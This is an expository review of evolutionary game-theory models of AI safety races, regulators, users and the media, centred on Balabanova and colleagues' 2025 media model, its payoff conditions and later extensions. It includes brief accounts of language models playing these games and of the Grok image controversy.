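# Media in evolutionary models of AI development: Balabanova and co-authors' 2025 paper and the research programme behind it

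## Models of AI races, regulators and users, 2019 to 2024

Evolutionary models of AI development are mathematical models of how companies, regulators and users change their behaviour when they copy whoever is doing best. Researchers use them to study when AI developers will build safely, and which penalties, pledges or regulators would change that choice. Much of the work comes from a loose group around The Anh Han of Teesside University, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts, who presented their first model of an AI race in 2019. In March 2025 a larger team, listed alphabetically from Nataliya Balabanova, added the media as a party with its own interests. Their model builds on the earlier ones, which began with two developers competing for a prize.

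### How strategies spread

John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory in 1973 to explain contests between animals (Han, 2022, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*). Unlike classical game theory, it does not assume that players reason their way to the best move. Each encounter gives a player a payoff, a number for what it gained or lost. A high payoff means more offspring in biology and more imitators in the social version of the theory. A strategy's payoff depends on what everyone else is doing, so its success can change as it spreads.

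For very large populations the standard tool is the replicator dynamics. Suppose a share x of the population plays strategy A and the rest play B, with average payoffs f_A and f_B. Then x changes at the rate

x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B).

Strategy A spreads while it earns more than strategy B and shrinks while it earns less. Growth is slow when either strategy is rare, because there are few players to copy or few left to convert. A mix of strategies is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

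The group usually simulates about 100 players, a population small enough that the models must account for chance. At each step one player compares itself with another and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other player's lead in payoff and β sets how closely players attend to payoffs. The chance of copying is 50% when β is zero, and about 73% when β is 0.1 and the lead is 10. Occasionally a player also tries a strategy at random, which is called a mutation. If mutations are rare, a new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the population spends nearly all its time in states where everyone uses the same strategy. The usual result is the share of time spent in each of these states.

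Researchers often use a shortcut instead of running the simulation. In a large population, strategy A takes over from strategy B more easily than B takes over from A if A earns more on average when half the players use each. Game theorists then call A risk-dominant.

This method may not suit the AI industry. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) concede in *Both eyes open* that the large companies building language models may look further ahead than imitators do. They defend the method as a first approximation, partly because firms are unsure what a new technology is worth and are likely to watch what works for others.

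### The race model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing for a prize B, the gain from being first to dominate some field with AI. A developer that works safely needs W rounds to finish, at a cost c per round. One that skips the safety work avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. During the race, the two divide a small market benefit b each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes B, and they split it if they tie.

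With probability p_r, a developer that is unsafe throughout the race suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. In the main version of the model, its rival loses nothing, and effects on the public are not included.

The clearest results concern short races, where the prize dwarfs the gains along the way. The group's usual figures are B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4 and c = 1, so the prize is worth 100 per round against a market benefit of 4. Dropping b and c leaves these average payoffs per round:

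| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p_r) × sB/W | (1 − p_r) × sB/2W |

The factor s enters because a faster race packs the same prize into fewer rounds.

Two comparisons divide the possible races into zones. A population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones if B/2W exceeds (1 − p_r) × sB/2W, which simplifies to

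p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Copying favours safety if the safe row of the table adds up to more than the unsafe row. That requires B/2W to exceed (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The second threshold is always higher than the first. Han and colleagues call the region above it the compliance zone, where safe behaviour benefits the group most and also spreads. In the innovation zone, below the first threshold, risk-taking benefits the group most and spreads. In the dilemma zone, between the two thresholds, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over.

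If s = 1.5, a developer that cuts corners works 1.5 times as fast, and the dilemma zone runs from a risk of about 0.33 to about 0.78. At a risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn 50 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 30 each, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 60 and leaves its rival with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 0.7, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns only 45, less than the 50 it would earn by working safely, so a wholly safe population would be stable. Copying still drives developers towards unsafe work, because a safe developer earns nothing when it meets an unsafe one, which happens often in a mixed population.

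Retaliation does not help in a short race. A developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up. The problem is worse with more competitors. With five developers and the same s, the top of the dilemma zone rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one reckless developer can take the prize from all the others.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that the round-by-round benefits matter more, and the chance of being caught becomes more important than speed. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, a safe population earns more than an unsafe one only when the risk exceeds 0.5, but the retaliating strategy has an advantage over the unsafe one from 0.25 upwards. Between those values, developers are more careful than their own earnings justify, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking there.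 Most later models cover only the short race.

### Penalties, rewards and over-regulation

Punishing unsafe behaviour is the right remedy in the dilemma zone, but in the innovation zone it lowers welfare, as the model measures it. The group calls this over-regulation. With s = 1.5 and a risk of only 0.2, for example, unsafe developers facing one another earn 60 each per round and safe ones earn 50, so a penalty that made everyone develop safely would reduce each developer's payoff by 10 per round.

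In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, first posted in October 2020, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) tested the point by letting developers punish or reward each other. They added two safe strategies, both of which somewhat slow the developer that uses them. One slows down a rival after an unsafe move, for example by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media. The other speeds up a rival that behaved safely.

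Punishment reduced unsafe behaviour in much of the dilemma zone, even when it was inefficient. When it was heavy enough to bring both developers to a standstill, the punishing strategy had the advantage over the unsafe one across the whole zone. Punishment became a problem when it slowed the punisher only a little and the target a lot. The punisher was then the faster of the two, and its strategy spread even at low risk, in races where the group would have gained from speed.

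Rewards did no such damage, but in most conditions they were no better than punishment at suppressing unsafe work in the dilemma zone, and often worse. A developer that rewards others always does worse than a safe developer that accepts the help and gives none, so rewarders stay rare. They still help safety spread, because they displace unsafe developers and are then displaced by safe developers that give no rewards. This works well only if a reward speeds up the recipient much more than it slows the giver. If it slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the recipient by 3, with s = 1.5, the rewarding strategy beats the unsafe one at risks above 0.44 instead of above 0.78. Han and colleagues therefore advise rewards where nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and penalties where the risk is known to be high.

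How much over-regulation matters depends on whose losses count. These papers measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, so their case against blanket penalties applies to technologies whose failures mostly hurt their developers. In a supplement to the race model, Han and colleagues let a setback destroy part of a safe rival's earnings too. The thresholds for short races did not change, but this is limited reassurance because a safe developer racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders to a related model, over-regulation stopped being an important concern once the harm was large enough. In their example, the harm was equal to 20% of what society gains from having the new AI early.

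### Punishing only broken pledges

A regulator that knew p_r and s could punish risk-taking in the dilemma zone and leave the innovation zone alone. But nobody knows these values early in a technology's life, and by the time they are known it may be too late to change course. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a rule that works without this knowledge. In their model, each developer may pledge to work safely before the race, and the pledge binds only if both make it. Developers who break the pledge by cutting corners face a penalty, while those who decline to make it may take risks freely.

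The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge and punish | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledges, and slows a rival that cheats; unsafe without an agreement |
| Pledge and comply | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledges, but never punishes; unsafe without an agreement |
| Pledge and cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taking | No | Always unsafe, with no penalty |
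| Safe without a pledge | No | Always safe |

With s = 1.5, open risk-takers dominated at low risk, where speed benefits the group. Developers that pledge and punish dominated the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe developers dominated at higher risks without needing a pledge. Punishment with no option to pledge did worse. It suppressed risk-taking across much of the innovation zone when it harmed the target a lot and the punisher little, and it left much of the dilemma zone unsafe when it was inefficient.

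In the low-risk case, developers that openly take risks can avoid punishment by refusing to pledge. In the dilemma zone, developers have a reason to pledge because signatories also cut corners on safety when a rival refuses, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Refusing therefore brings no head start, while two signatories earn more from a safe race. The arrangement depends on the threat that both developers will take risks if one refuses. In the model, a setback hurts only those who took the risk. Relying on this threat would be much less comfortable if setbacks could also hurt bystanders.

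An outside institution can punish pledge-breakers in place of their rivals. Han and colleagues removed the punishing strategy, let an institution cut a pledge-breaker's speed by 1 or by 0.5, and found much the same pattern, though the smaller cut helped less in the dilemma zone. Enforcement has to be strong enough, since some cheats survived when rivals did the punishing and lost as much speed as they took from the target. In *Evolutionary game theory*, a brief for non-specialists, Han (2023) concluded that companies should be able to make binding safety agreements and suffer no repercussions if they opt out. Bova and colleagues, who otherwise favour such agreements, add that these agreements do not account for harm to third parties and so cannot replace government targets where that harm exists.

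### Users and regulators with interests of their own

In all these models, penalties come from a rival or from an institution that does not weigh the cost of enforcement. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, made the enforcer a player. Their model has separate populations of users, developers and regulators, and each interaction involves one of each. The user decides whether to adopt the AI system. The developer builds it safely, at an extra cost c_P, or unsafely. The regulator decides whether to enforce the rules, at a cost c_R. A user gains b_U from adopting a safe system and ε times that amount from adopting an unsafe one, where ε may be negative, meaning that the system harms the user. An unsafe developer caught by an enforcing regulator loses u.

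The race itself has gone. Developers no longer compete for a prize, and the temptation to be unsafe is only the saved cost.

In the baseline version regulation collapses. The regulator receives funding b_R whenever a user adopts the system, whether or not it has enforced anything. Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of safe developers, and v the cost of carrying out a punishment. A regulator that enforces then earns more than one that does not by

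−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

Both terms reduce the regulator's payoff from enforcing, so the regulator always does better by not regulating. Once regulators stop, safety only lowers developers' payoffs, so they drop it. Users keep adopting if even an unsafe system benefits them, and refuse if it would harm them. Raising the fine u has no effect because no regulator imposes it.

One solution is to pay regulators a reward, b_fo, for each unsafe developer they catch. The difference becomes −c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v), which can be positive, but only while there are unsafe developers to catch. As developers become safe, y approaches 1, and regulators earn fewer rewards and stop enforcing again. Unsafe development then returns, followed by enforcement. Alalawi and colleagues found repeating cycles of this kind in which users kept adopting AI systems throughout. In their simulations of finite populations,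 trust never developed and nobody adopted the systems if unsafe ones did users real harm.

Bova and colleagues had met the same difficulty a year earlier in a version of the race model where a government licenses and pays private auditors. Auditors choose whether to invest in good detection, and developers see that choice before deciding how to behave. A "bounty" for each violation caught fails because good auditors deter unsafe behaviour, so they find no violations, earn nothing and stop investing. A "vigilant" payment goes to every auditor, and the government takes it back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. If poor auditors catch nobody, this payment need only cover the extra cost of good auditing. Under this scheme, many but not all auditors in the dilemma zone invested. The government must keep considerable expertise of its own to discover what auditors missed.

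Alalawi and colleagues tried a different repair, which puts the pressure on regulators in the hands of users. Under conditional trust a user adopts the system only if the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator now loses its funding along with its users, and the difference in earnings becomes

−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y).

The middle term is new, and it remains above zero even when all developers are safe. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators in a fully safe market do better by enforcing the rules once more than an eighth of users trust conditionally. In simulations with that enforcement cost, conditional trust led to adoption, enforcement and safe development at every reward size tested, including zero, whether or not unsafe AI harmed its users.

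At an enforcement cost of 5, the funding no longer covers the work, even if every user trusts conditionally. Regulators then enforce the rules only when the reward for catching offenders is large, and only in cycles. If unsafe systems are harmful, developers never build safe systems and users never adopt AI. If unsafe systems are useful on balance, careful users are worse off than careless ones because they refuse a product that would have benefited them. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced AI, where evaluators need expensive computing and compete with developers for staff. They recommend public investment in the capacity to evaluate these systems.

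Conditional trust also requires information about the regulator. The model assumes that every user knows accurately, before deciding, whether the regulator does its job, and gets this information without effort or expense. Alalawi and colleagues suggested that academics and commentators could provide it, and that a later model might include them as another population.

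## The media model of March 2025

Han's group added commentators at a workshop on modelling AI governance at Teesside University on 10–12 March 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, paid for the event. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) presented the model in a preprint that month. Its 18 authors, with Han as corresponding author, are the 18 workshop participants listed by Teesside University (2025). *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published the article (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) online on 30 April 2026.

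In this model, users get their information from the commentariat, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders who advise them on whether to adopt an AI system. Good advice costs money to produce, and commentators supply it only if they profit from doing so.

### Four players and their payoffs

Each encounter involves one commentator, one user, one developer and one regulator, who come from four separate populations. Each has two options.

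| Player | Options | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator | Investigate, or guess | b_I for a correct recommendation | c_I to investigate; c_w for a wrong recommendation |
| User | Follow recommendations, or never adopt | b_U from a safe system; εb_U from an unsafe one | Harm from an unsafe system if ε is negative |
| Developer | Build safely, or unsafely | b_P if the user adopts | c_P for safety; a fine u if caught |
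| Regulator | Enforce the rules, or not | b_R if the user adopts; b_fo for catching an unsafe developer | c_R to enforce; v to punish |

A commentator who investigates is always right, an assumption that later models relax. One who guesses avoids the investigation cost c_I and is wrong with probability p_w. (One sentence of the preprint reverses this definition, but the payoff tables use p_w as the chance of error throughout.) Commentators gain or lose reputation only when a user follows their advice, but they bear the cost of investigating either way.

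The model has two versions. In Model I, commentators investigate developers and recommend a system if its developer is safe. An unsafe developer that they expose sells nothing. In Model II, they investigate regulators and recommend adoption if the regulator enforces the rules, whether or not the developer is safe. An unsafe developer under such a regulator therefore still sells its system, but pays a fine.

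When all commentators investigate, Model II gives users, developers and regulators exactly the payoffs of the 2024 conditional-trust game, but it adds a cost for information that users previously got free. Model I departs further from that game because users learn about the developer directly and no longer have to rely on the regulator.

Neither version contains a race, and nor does the 2024 model, so developers have no rival to beat or prize to win, and they gain no speed by skipping safety work. In the simulations, safety costs a developer 0.5 and a sale brings in 4, so a careful developer whose system users adopt keeps most of its earnings. A finding that press scrutiny makes developers safe in the media model is therefore weak evidence about whether it would do so in the dilemma zone of a race.

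### When investigation pays

Suppose that every user follows recommendations. A commentator who investigates earns b_I − c_I. One who guesses earns b_I when right and loses c_w when wrong, an average of (1 − p_w)b_I − p_w c_w. Investigation earns more if

p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

The sum b_I + c_w is the difference between a commentator's payoff for being right and for being wrong. Balabanova and colleagues set p_w at 0.5 in their simulations, so a guess is as likely to be wrong as right. The sum must then exceed 1 if an investigation costs 0.5, and 10 if it costs 5.

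If only a share x of users follow recommendations, the left-hand side falls to x p_w(b_I + c_w). With stakes of 2 and a cost of 0.5, investigation is worthwhile only when more than half of users follow recommendations.

A commentator earns b_I for correctly reporting that a developer is safe or unsafe, so this reward, unlike the bounties in the earlier models, is still available once developers are safe.

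But this depends on p_w staying fixed however developers behave. In Model I, the chance of error for a commentator who recommends every system without investigating is the share of unsafe developers. As more developers become safe, that chance falls towards zero, and so does the reason to investigate. The cycles of the 2024 model might well return in that case, but holding p_w constant rules them out by assumption.

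The commentators' self-interest is also rather narrow, since their only temptation is to save effort. They do not exaggerate to win an audience, and developers cannot buy their favour, although Balabanova and colleagues note in their introduction that the media can shape the public agenda as well as report on it. A guess is as likely to condemn a safe developer as to clear an unsafe one, and the model assumes that mistakes come to light and damage the commentator's reputation.

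### Watching developers or watching regulators

The preprint's stability tables cover states in which each population uses a single strategy. The four eigenvalues listed for each state are what a player in each population would gain by switching strategy, so the state is stable when all four are negative.

Take Model I with every commentator investigating and every user following the advice. A safe developer earns b_P − c_P, while an unsafe one sells nothing and earns zero, so safety pays if b_P > c_P. The regulator's funding depends on adoption, but adoption now depends on what commentators report about the developer. A regulator that stops enforcing saves c_R and loses nothing. The stable good outcome therefore has honest reporting, safe developers and no enforcement. (The preprint's list of stable states names a different one, with unsafe developers and active regulators, but its own eigenvalue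 table rules that out, since regulators there would gain by giving up enforcement.)

In Model II, a lax regulator loses its funding, as in the 2024 model, so when developers are safe, a regulator does better by enforcing the rules if b_R > c_R. The press does not scrutinise developers, and under an active regulator they make the sale whether or not they are safe. A safe developer earns b_P − c_P and an unsafe one earns b_P − u, so safety is the better choice only if the fine, u, exceeds the cost of safety, c_P.

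| Condition for the good outcome | Model I: commentators watch developers | Model II: commentators watch regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators investigate | p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I | p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I |
| Developers build safely | b_P > c_P | u > c_P |
| Regulators enforce | Not needed, and they do not | b_R > c_R |

With sales and funding worth 4, a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, whether the models differ depends on the cost of enforcement. At 0.5, the good outcome is stable in both models, provided that investigation is worth its cost. At 5, Model II loses its good outcome, while Model I is unaffected. When Balabanova and colleagues solved the equations numerically for very large populations, the two models behaved much alike except when investigation had a low cost and enforcement cost 5. In those cases, commentators in Model II still have reason to investigate, but they find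 lax regulators and advise against adoption, so users avoid unsafe systems but go without AI.

In Model I, too, a small share of investigating commentators is enough to make safety pay. If guesses are coin tosses, all users follow advice and no regulator enforces, that share only has to exceed c_P/b_P, which is one in eight with these figures. Safety can pay even without investigation if the guesses are good enough. A safe developer then earns (1 − p_w)b_P − c_P and an unsafe one p_w b_P, so safety pays if commentators are wrong less than about 44% of the time. Users would miss some safe systems because of bad advice, but developers would have no reason to build unsafe ones. The stark choice in the simulations between honest reporting and unsafe AI depends largely on setting p_w at exactly 0.5.

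Judging by these conditions, watching developers looks like the better use of the media. It requires neither an effective fine nor a well-funded regulator, and Balabanova and colleagues suggest that this "soft" regulation could substitute for institutional regulation where none exists.

That comparison assumes an investigation costs the same in both models, which seems doubtful. Alalawi and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be expensive to evaluate, and a journalist may find it easier to check whether a regulator carries out inspections than whether a model is safe. If investigating a developer cost 5 and investigating a regulator 0.5, the stakes would have to exceed 10 in Model I but only 1 in Model II. Soft regulation also works only through lost sales, and users in the model have no reason to refuse a system that serves them well but harms somebody else.

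### How reporting collapses

If reputational stakes are too low, commentators guess. When their advice is no better than a coin toss and there is no enforcement, a safe developer earns 1.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2, so developers abandon safety. Users' response then depends on ε.

In most of the simulations ε is 0.2, so an unsafe system is worth 0.8 to a user and a safe one is worth 4. Because even an unsafe system has some value, users do better by following bad advice than by never adopting, so they keep following it. Commentators recommend adoption half the time, which gives users an average payoff of 0.4. In Model I this state is stable whenever investigation brings no net benefit, guesses are too inaccurate to keep developers building safe systems, and the reward for catching offenders is less than the cost of enforcement. Developers are also worse off, earning 2 instead of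 the 3.5 they would earn in the good outcome. They would benefit as a group from honest commentary, but they have no way to bring it about in the model.

If ε is negative, a state with no AI adoption, investigation, safety work or enforcement is stable in both models, whatever the values of the other parameters. Commentators have no audience to reward them, so they do not investigate, and without investigation users have no reason to start listening. The good outcome can also be stable under these conditions. The outcome then depends on where the population starts, and raising b_I or c_w will not move a population to the good outcome once its users have stopped listening.

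Balabanova and colleagues also simulated finite populations, beginning with commentators who always investigate. In Model I, users came to trust, developers came to build safe systems, and regulators did not enforce. In Model II, users, developers and regulators all cooperated over a wide range of settings. Balabanova and colleagues report one exception, a market where the enforcement cost is 5 and even unsafe systems benefit users.

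They then let commentators choose, with the cost of investigation set at 5. They consider this figure unrealistically high and used it as a hard test. When the reward for accuracy and the penalty for error were both low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Raising the reward and penalty restored factual reporting. Results at a cost of 0.5 were very similar.

Regulators again did little in Model I, where the parameters gave them little reason to act. Enforcement cost a regulator 0.5 and could gain it at most 0.5, even if every developer was unsafe and every commentator was guessing. The Model I runs therefore could not show whether regulators and the press might reinforce each other when both watch developers. In Model II, honest reporting strengthened the case for enforcement.

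Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the cost of investigation is decisive, and they recommend reducing it through more transparency from developers and regulators and in AI systems themselves. They also call for managing the incentives and costs of high-quality commentary, but don't say who should pay for it. The condition for investigating supports the advice on costs fairly directly. But transparency would probably also make guesses more accurate, which weakens the incentive to investigate. If p_w fell to 0.2, an investigation costing 0.5 would need stakes above 2.5 instead of 1. This would do little damage when enforcement costs are low, because guesses that accurate can sustain safe development in either model.

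### Language models as players

Balabanova and colleagues also had large language models play the game, using software developed by some of the same researchers. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source program that combines a payoff table with a text template to produce a prompt for each player, then records the choices and payoffs. They tested four language models on the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, in five languages. The models' choices varied with the language and sometimes differed greatly from the predictions of game theory. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) later extended the program to a public goods game, in which several players decide whether to contribute to a common pool.

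For the media model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now old, played all four roles in a game. Each game lasted one round, and the players had no assigned personalities and could not communicate. The prompt described the roles, listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices and instructed the language model to choose Option A or Option B. Balabanova and colleagues used these neutral labels because words such as "trust" might sway a language model.

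Some of the results matched the theory. Commentators investigated when the reputational benefit was high enough. When there was no reputational benefit, a larger penalty for mistakes made them more likely to investigate. In Model I, developers were mostly safe and regulators never enforced. In Model II, however, regulators still mostly failed to enforce, and developers were less safe than the theory predicts. Regulators played by Mistral Large enforced slightly more often than those played by GPT-4o, while commentators played by GPT-4o investigated more often than those played by Mistral Large.

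The agreement over regulators in Model I weakly supports the theory. Enforcement there lowers a regulator's payoff or leaves it unchanged, and a language model can see this from the payoff table. In Model II the best choice depends on what the other three players will do. The evolutionary model lets populations adjust to one another over many rounds of copying, but the language models played a single round with no history.

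The prompt may also have confused the language models. For the regulator, the developer and the user, it describes the lax or distrustful choice first, but the payoff list always gives the cooperative choice as Option A. The description also includes the risk of a developer falling behind competitors, although the payoffs include no competitors. Balabanova and colleagues attribute users' steady adoption to the positive value of unsafe AI, but the sample prompt in their appendix gives users a loss from unsafe AI, equivalent to an ε of −0.1.

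In a companion paper from the workshop, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the 2024 game, which has no media, and found that the results depended heavily on the language model. When trust was unconditional, the evolutionary model usually predicted that users would adopt unsafe AI and regulators would not enforce the rules. With GPT-4o, users mostly refused to adopt AI, and regulators enforced the rules more often as the reward for catching offenders rose. Making trust conditional on the regulator's reputation led GPT-4o's players towards adoption, enforcement and safe development in the one-round games. The same change produced little trust with Mistral Large.

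## Media without regulators, and users who check for themselves

In the media model of March 2025, commentators bear the burden of investigating and a regulator is always present. Balabanova co-wrote two later models that shift the burden of getting good information to users. In one, users buy it from the media and there is no regulator. In the other, they do the checking themselves.

### Paying for reliable reports

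Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) presented *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* at an artificial-life conference in Kyoto in October. Their model has populations of users and developers. The media no longer have payoffs of their own and come in two fixed kinds. Free media don't investigate developers, and recommend for or against them at random with equal probability. Paid media judge a developer correctly with probability q, and a user who follows them pays c_i.

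A safe system is worth b_u to a user and an unsafe one costs the user c_u, which gives these average payoffs:

| User strategy | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | b_u | −c_u |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Follow free media | b_u/2 | −c_u/2 |
| Follow paid media | qb_u − c_i | −(1 − q)c_u − c_i |

A developer gains b_c when a user adopts its system and pays c_c to make it safe. If every user follows the paid media, a safe developer earns qb_c − c_c on average. An unsafe one sells only when the media get it wrong, and earns (1 − q)b_c. Safety therefore pays if

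(2q − 1)b_c > c_c.

In one of the paper's examples, q is 0.9, b_c is 0.4 and c_c is 0.2. The left-hand side is then 0.32, so developers do better by being safe. With the same b_c and c_c, this holds as long as the media are right more than 75% of the time. Users who don't follow the paid media treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so if only some users follow it, the left-hand side has to be multiplied by their share. In this example, that share must exceed 62.5% for developers to do better by being safe.

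That is a lot of paying readers compared with Spain, where 9% of respondents pay for digital news, against an average of 15%, according to the University of Navarra's *Subscription, utility, and brand* (2026). The comparison is loose, since c_i need not be a subscription and investigations also reach people who never paid for them. The model leaves out these free riders, who would make good information cheaper for users but leave the outlet with less money to produce it.

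### Vigilance and complacency

Whether users want to pay depends on how many developers are safe. Call that share y. Paid media beat blind adoption if

qc_u(1 − y) > (1 − q)b_u y + c_i.

The left-hand side is the harm that a user avoids. The right-hand side is the benefits lost when the media wrongly condemn a safe system, plus the fee. In the same example b_u is 0.4, c_u is 0.8 and c_i is 0.05, so paid media are better than blind adoption when fewer than about 88% of developers are safe, and better than refusing everything when more than about 30% are. Free media are never the best choice, because they give a user exactly half the payoff of blind adoption. If that payoff is positive, the user should adopt everything, and if it is negative, the user should adopt nothing.

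The 88% threshold produces a cycle. When all developers are safe, a user who adopts blindly earns 0.4 and one who follows the paid media earns 0.31. Users copy the blind adopters, and the paid media's following drops below the 62.5% needed to keep developers safe. Unsafe developers then earn more and spread. Once the share of safe developers falls below 88%, paying for information becomes worthwhile again, and if enough users return in time, safety recovers. In the March 2025 model, a fixed error rate for guesses ruled out cycles among commentators. The media's accuracy is fixed here too, but the cycle still arises because users stop following the media.

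The recovery may come too late, because a market in which every developer is unsafe and every user refuses to adopt is stable for any positive cost of safety. A lone user who starts paying for reports only loses money, and a lone developer who turns safe only adds to its costs. A market of safe developers and users who adopt without checking would be stable only if the cost of safety were negative.

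Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the example with users split equally among the four strategies. The market cycled indefinitely when 50% of developers were safe at the start, but collapsed when only 45% were. Paid media are the best choice for a user even at 45%, but only a quarter of users follow them at the start, so unsafe development keeps spreading while the others switch.

To see how common collapse is, they tried 1,172,286 starting states, with c_c and c_i both at 0.1. Of these, 38.6% ended in full defection, with no safe developers and no adoption. This is a share of a grid of possible starts, and nobody knows where on the grid a real market would begin. (The equations printed in the paper also contain an extra factor, absent from the standard replicator dynamics for more than two strategies, which may affect the percentage.)

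The cooperation rate averaged 0.54 over all the starts. This rate is the mean of the share of developers who are safe and the share of encounters in which the user adopts. The measure is awkward because a market where everyone adopts unsafe systems scores 0.5. The overall average also obscures the difference between markets that collapsed and those that didn't. If the collapsed markets scored close to zero, the others must have averaged nearly 0.9.

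Cooperation also broke down in the simulations when safety cost more than about 0.25 or paid media more than about 0.35. The 0.25 limit fits the condition for safety, under which safety can cost at most 0.32 even if every user follows the paid media. The 0.35 limit looks too high, because by the payoff table paid reports are worth at most about 0.21 to a user. They reach that value when two-thirds of developers are safe and an uninformed user would do equally well by adopting or refusing. Any cooperation at prices above 0.21 may be a temporary effect of the starting mix or a product of the extra factor.

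Simulations of finite populations gave more hopeful results. With 100 users, 50 developers, c_c at 0.1 and c_i at 0.05, populations that began in full defection consistently reached high levels of cooperation. Random experiments and noisy imitation make this possible. When nobody adopts, an unsafe developer's payoff is only 0.1 higher than a safe one's, and with β = 1 the safe developer copies it about 52% of the time, if payoffs are averages per game as the formula indicates. Safe development can therefore spread by chance until paid media become worthwhile. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report that their results survive stronger imitation if random experiments are frequent enough. However, companies may not experiment with costly safety work while no customer rewards it.

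### Harm to people who are not users

Balabanova and co-authors acknowledge their model's simplifications. Its media make mistakes but have no bias, although biased outlets may be more profitable. Each user follows a single source, so no user sees conflicting reports. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues suggest giving each outlet a starting opinion of all developers, from complete trust to complete distrust, which the outlet revises only if it spends enough to discover the truth.

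A more serious limit is that an unsafe system in the model harms only its user. The model leaves out copyright violations, biased decisions against minorities and political polarisation. As in the March 2025 model, users have no reason to refuse a system that serves them well but harms others. They therefore have no reason to pay for reports on it, and more accurate media would not change their choices.

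Something like this happened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked it to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The coverage caused worldwide outrage, but Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January (Reuters, *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash*, 2026). Kantrowitz (2026), who first published the data, noted that downloads surged just as the news broke.

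An analyst quoted by Reuters thought the growth came mainly from promotion on X, so it isn't evidence that bad publicity attracts users. Still, any loss of users was too small to stop the growth. The people in the photographs were not the ones choosing the product, and some users wanted the function that did the damage.

Publicity can still influence companies in other ways. After the outcry and the opening of official investigations, X stopped Grok's account on the platform from producing such images, although the separate chatbot still made them on request in February. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a similar case when introducing their model. After the news site Vox exposed contract clauses that barred departing OpenAI employees from disparaging the company, OpenAI dropped them. The clauses harmed staff but gave users little reason to leave. The model doesn't include embarrassment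 or official investigations, so it probably understates the influence of the press in such cases.

### Trust as less frequent checking

The programme's earlier models treat trusting an AI system and adopting it as the same act. Alalawi and colleagues ask whether users "trust and hence use" a system, and Balabanova and colleagues describe a single choice of "trusting and adopting" it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Trust as Monitoring*, first posted that March as *Trust or Check?*. Balabanova is one of the paper's six equal first authors. They argue that trust is a decision to check a system less often, which influences adoption but is distinct from it.

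The definition comes from earlier work on repeated games. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied players who check a partner's every move until it has cooperated often enough, and only occasionally after that. These players could outcompete players who always checked when checking noticeably reduced their payoff. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, justify the new definition by pointing out that if trust simply means cooperating, nobody can ask whether trust causes cooperation. In their simulations it did, most strongly where the temptation to cheat was high. Trust also helped when players made mistakes, because a trusting player often failed to notice an isolated slip and so did not retaliate.

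Bashir and colleagues apply the idea to a user who meets the same developer ten times. Each check costs the user ε and shows correctly whether the developer was safe. A safe system is worth 4 per round, and in the main simulations an unsafe one costs the user 0.8. The user has five strategies:

| Strategy | Conduct | Payoff per round, safe developer | Payoff per round, unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
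| Always adopt | Never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | Never checks | 0 | 0 |
| Always check | Adopts at first, then only if the last check was good | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε |
| Learn to trust | Always checks until three safe rounds in a row, then adopts and checks a quarter of the time | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε |
| Learn to distrust | Always checks until three unsafe rounds in a row, then refuses and checks a quarter of the time | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε |

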